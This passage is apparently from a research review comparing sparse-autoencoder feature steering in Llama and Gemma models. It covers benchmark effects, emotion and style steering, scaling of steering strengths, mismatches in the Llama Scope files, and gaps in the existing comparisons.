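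Most of the MMLU gain from steering Gemma could come from giving answers in a valid form. In one run, the model scored 56.3% with steering, but it scored 55.4% without steering when it was only allowed to answer A, B, C or D. The researchers reply that steering still reached 55.1% after they left out every feature to do with formatting. That rules out formatting features as the whole cause, but the score is no higher than the unsteered model's when limited to the four letters.

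The choice of features mattered, though. When the researchers picked the same number of features at random, accuracy on MMLU fell to 6.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so most of those replies probably contained no valid answer.

### Emotions and literary style

*Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* steers the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B toward 27 emotions, at a layer about halfway through each model. To find candidate features, the researchers listed the 25 tokens that each feature's decoder direction promotes most and had a language model rate how well those tokens fitted the emotion. They then steered with the best candidates and had five LLM judges classify the generated text, counting an emotion only if at least three judges agreed.

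Steering produced all 27 emotions in Llama and 23 in Gemma, though joy and adoration in Llama required steering several features together. The gap may be due more to the judging than to the steering. Llama's text tended to name the emotion outright, while Gemma's suggested it through scenes and images, and the judges agreed more often when the text named it. When the judges were asked whether a text plausibly evoked the emotion, rather than whether it mainly expressed it, the two models scored almost the same.

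The tokens a feature promotes did not reliably predict the effect of steering it. A Llama feature that promotes words such as "comedy" and "comedian" mostly produced embarrassment, and one for "beauty" produced awe. Another, whose top tokens included "atmospheric" and "feeling", produced awe every time. This limits the case for describing features from the model's weights, as Liu and Deng do, at least for emotions in the middle layers.

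The researchers also steered Llama with random features, which revealed a problem with the judges. One random feature made the text incoherent, and the judges classified the result as "confusion" in six of seven samples. Without that control, the researchers might have listed the feature as one for the emotion of confusion.

In each model, the researchers found a feature associated with phrases like "As a language model, I". Turning it up made both models present themselves more firmly as AI assistants. Turning it down didn't make either one describe feelings, and at high negative strengths the text became incoherent. Berg and colleagues got a very different result on Llama 3.3 70B, where turning down a single feature made nearly every reply claim consciousness. But they prompted the model to attend to its own processing, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. On Llama 3.1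 8B, turning down the assistant feature while turning up another for a reverent, grateful voice produced a first-person account of experience without a disclaimer in only 1 of 25 replies.

### Why equal strengths are not equal changes

The literary study used much larger numbers for Gemma than for Llama.

| Feature | Llama: worked at | Llama: broke down at | Gemma: worked at | Gemma: broke down at |
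|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 8–14 | — | 200–1,200 | — |
| "Show, don't tell" style | 4.5 | 7.5 | 80 | Strained at 120 |
| AI assistant persona | 4 | 12 | 300 | About 600 |

The researchers put the gap at 75 to 100 times and attribute it mainly to the lengths of the decoder directions. They measured lengths of 0.87 to 2.14 for 40 features in Llama Scope's wide layer 15 dictionary, and lengths of exactly 1 for the features they checked in Gemma Scope.

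Decoder length can't be the explanation, because their own steering formula removes it:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \frac{\alpha}{\|\mathbf{d}\|}\,\mathbf{d}$$

Dividing $\mathbf{d}$ by its length gives it length 1, so a strength of $\alpha$ moves the residual stream by $\alpha$ units in both models. Without the division, the measured lengths would change the result by a factor of about two at most. Other studies show the same gap with other dictionaries. For example, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed only 10 units in Llama with Goodfire's dictionary, but went to 200 in Gemma 2 2B.

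It's much more likely that Gemma's residual stream vectors are far longer than Llama's, so the same number of units is a smaller fraction of their length. Lieberum and colleagues report that activation lengths in Gemma 2 vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites.

Ratios within one model don't have this problem, and they look similar in the two families. For the two features with a recorded limit, trouble began at 1.7 and 3 times the working strength in Llama and at 1.5 and 2 times in Gemma.

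### Which Llama Scope files differ from the paper

The decoder lengths still matter to anyone steering with the downloaded files, and they conflict with the rescaling that He and colleagues describe. Gemma Scope doesn't have this problem because it resets its directions to length 1 after each training step.

A settings file for the wide layer 7 dictionary, in a copy on the code-hosting site GitCode (2024), lists the decoder length as not fixed. That might only describe the training, but it fits the lengths measured at layer 15 and suggests that the team uploaded at least some dictionaries before finishing the steps in the paper.

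The file also suggests a second difference. During training, the team scaled the activations so that their average length was $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. According to the paper, they later adjusted the weights to work on unscaled activations, but the normalisation setting in the file is still "dataset-wise". OpenMOSS's *Sparse Dictionary Models*, which documents the current version of the team's software, says this setting changes to "inference" after the adjustment. If the setting meant the same in 2024, the layer 7 dictionary still expects scaled activations.

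The consequences for steering can be large. The file gives an average activation length of 5.9 at layer 7, so the dictionary's input must be multiplied by $64 / 5.9 \approx 10.8$. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10.8 on that scale and a direction of length 1. It contributes 1 unit to the residual stream, about a sixth of the stream's typical length. A user who adds 10.8 units without rescaling would move the stream by almost twice its typical length, which would probably produce gibberish.

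Software that loads the files may make these corrections automatically. The evidence covers the settings at layer 7 and the lengths at layer 15, both for wide residual stream dictionaries, and other files may differ. A few lines of code are enough to check a file by measuring the length of the feature's direction and testing whether the dictionary reconstructs unscaled activations properly.

### Where the two families agree

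Prompting's advantage over steering holds up well across very different tests. AxBench found it with 500 concepts on Gemma, and Louapre found it with a single concept on Llama. Jørgensen and Hansen's improved features didn't overturn it. The main exception is resistance to jailbreaks, where Wang, Xu and colleagues found that steering did better than a safety prompt on both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

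Ordinary steering vectors come closer to SAE features in performance, and the results are mixed in both model families. They beat SAE features in AxBench. In CorrSteer's tests on Gemma, they did about as well on MMLU but much worse on HarmBench, where their results varied enormously between runs. On Llama, they did nearly as well as SAE features on safety and emotion. The results in neither family give a strong reason to prefer SAE features if the aim is only to control the output.

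CorrSteer multiplied all the steering strengths for Gemma 2 2B by the same number, in a test that clearly shows how narrow the range of useful strengths is. The third column comes from XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous.

| Multiplier | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
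| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

Doubling the steering strength eliminated the effect, much as raising it from 8.5 to above 10 did for the Eiffel Tower in Llama. According to the table, steering at the recommended strength raised Gemma's refusal rate by 14 percentage points on harmful requests and by nearly 20 points on safe ones. This undercuts the paper's claim that steering made Gemma refuse harmful requests without refusing many safe ones.

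Choosing a different feature can matter as much as changing the strength. On Gemma, choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering a good deal. On Llama 3.3 70B, Berg and Lulla found that features drawn from contrasting replies changed the model's choices in their 12 situations, while features found by searching labels didn't. Picking features by label alone works poorly in both families, though no study has shown that the same selection method is best for both.

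### Where they seem to disagree

Clamping worked better than adding for Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature on Llama. In AxBench's tests on Gemma, clamping did worse than adding on average, though clamping did markedly better on the 9B model than on the 2B. Jørgensen and Hansen's success with clamping on the 9B model fits that pattern, but they didn't try adding.

The disagreement may come from which features were steered, and how strongly, rather than from the model families. The two methods differ more when the feature's own activation is large relative to the steering strength. The Eiffel Tower feature can reach more than half of Louapre's steering strength without any steering, so the choice of method made a large difference. The two methods would do nearly the same thing for a feature that is rarely active, or one steered at many times its natural maximum. Louapre's finding comes from a single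 feature, whereas AxBench averaged over hundreds.

The dictionaries also differ. Liu and Deng found that encoder weights and decoder directions match much less closely in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope. AxBench's poor scores show that labels don't guarantee good steering even in Gemma Scope. Labels might predict steering less well in Llama Scope because of the weaker match, but Ronge and colleagues' examples from Llama Scope are too unrepresentative to settle the comparison.

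### Comparisons that are missing

AxBench tests its 500 concepts only on Gemma. Louapre closely replicated the test on Llama, but with one concept, a different judge and a dictionary trained by someone else. CorrSteer tests both families in the same way, but its Llama model has about three times as many parameters as its Gemma model. The literary study has the best-matched pair, an 8B Llama and a 9B Gemma with similar steering depths and dictionary widths, but it measures whether judges recognise an emotion, not whether the model still follows instructions or gets facts right.

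The studies on selecting features by their effect and on relabelling them also leave out Llama. Their methods need only a dictionary and access to the model, so there is no obvious reason they would fail on Llama. But the size of the improvement could be quite different in Llama Scope if its encoders and decoders match as loosely as Liu and Deng report.

There are no Gemma dictionaries trained on real conversations, so the evidence for Goodfire's preference for chat logs comes only from Llama. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters, so experiments on the family can't establish whether a Google model the size of Llama 3.3 70B would correct itself under steering.
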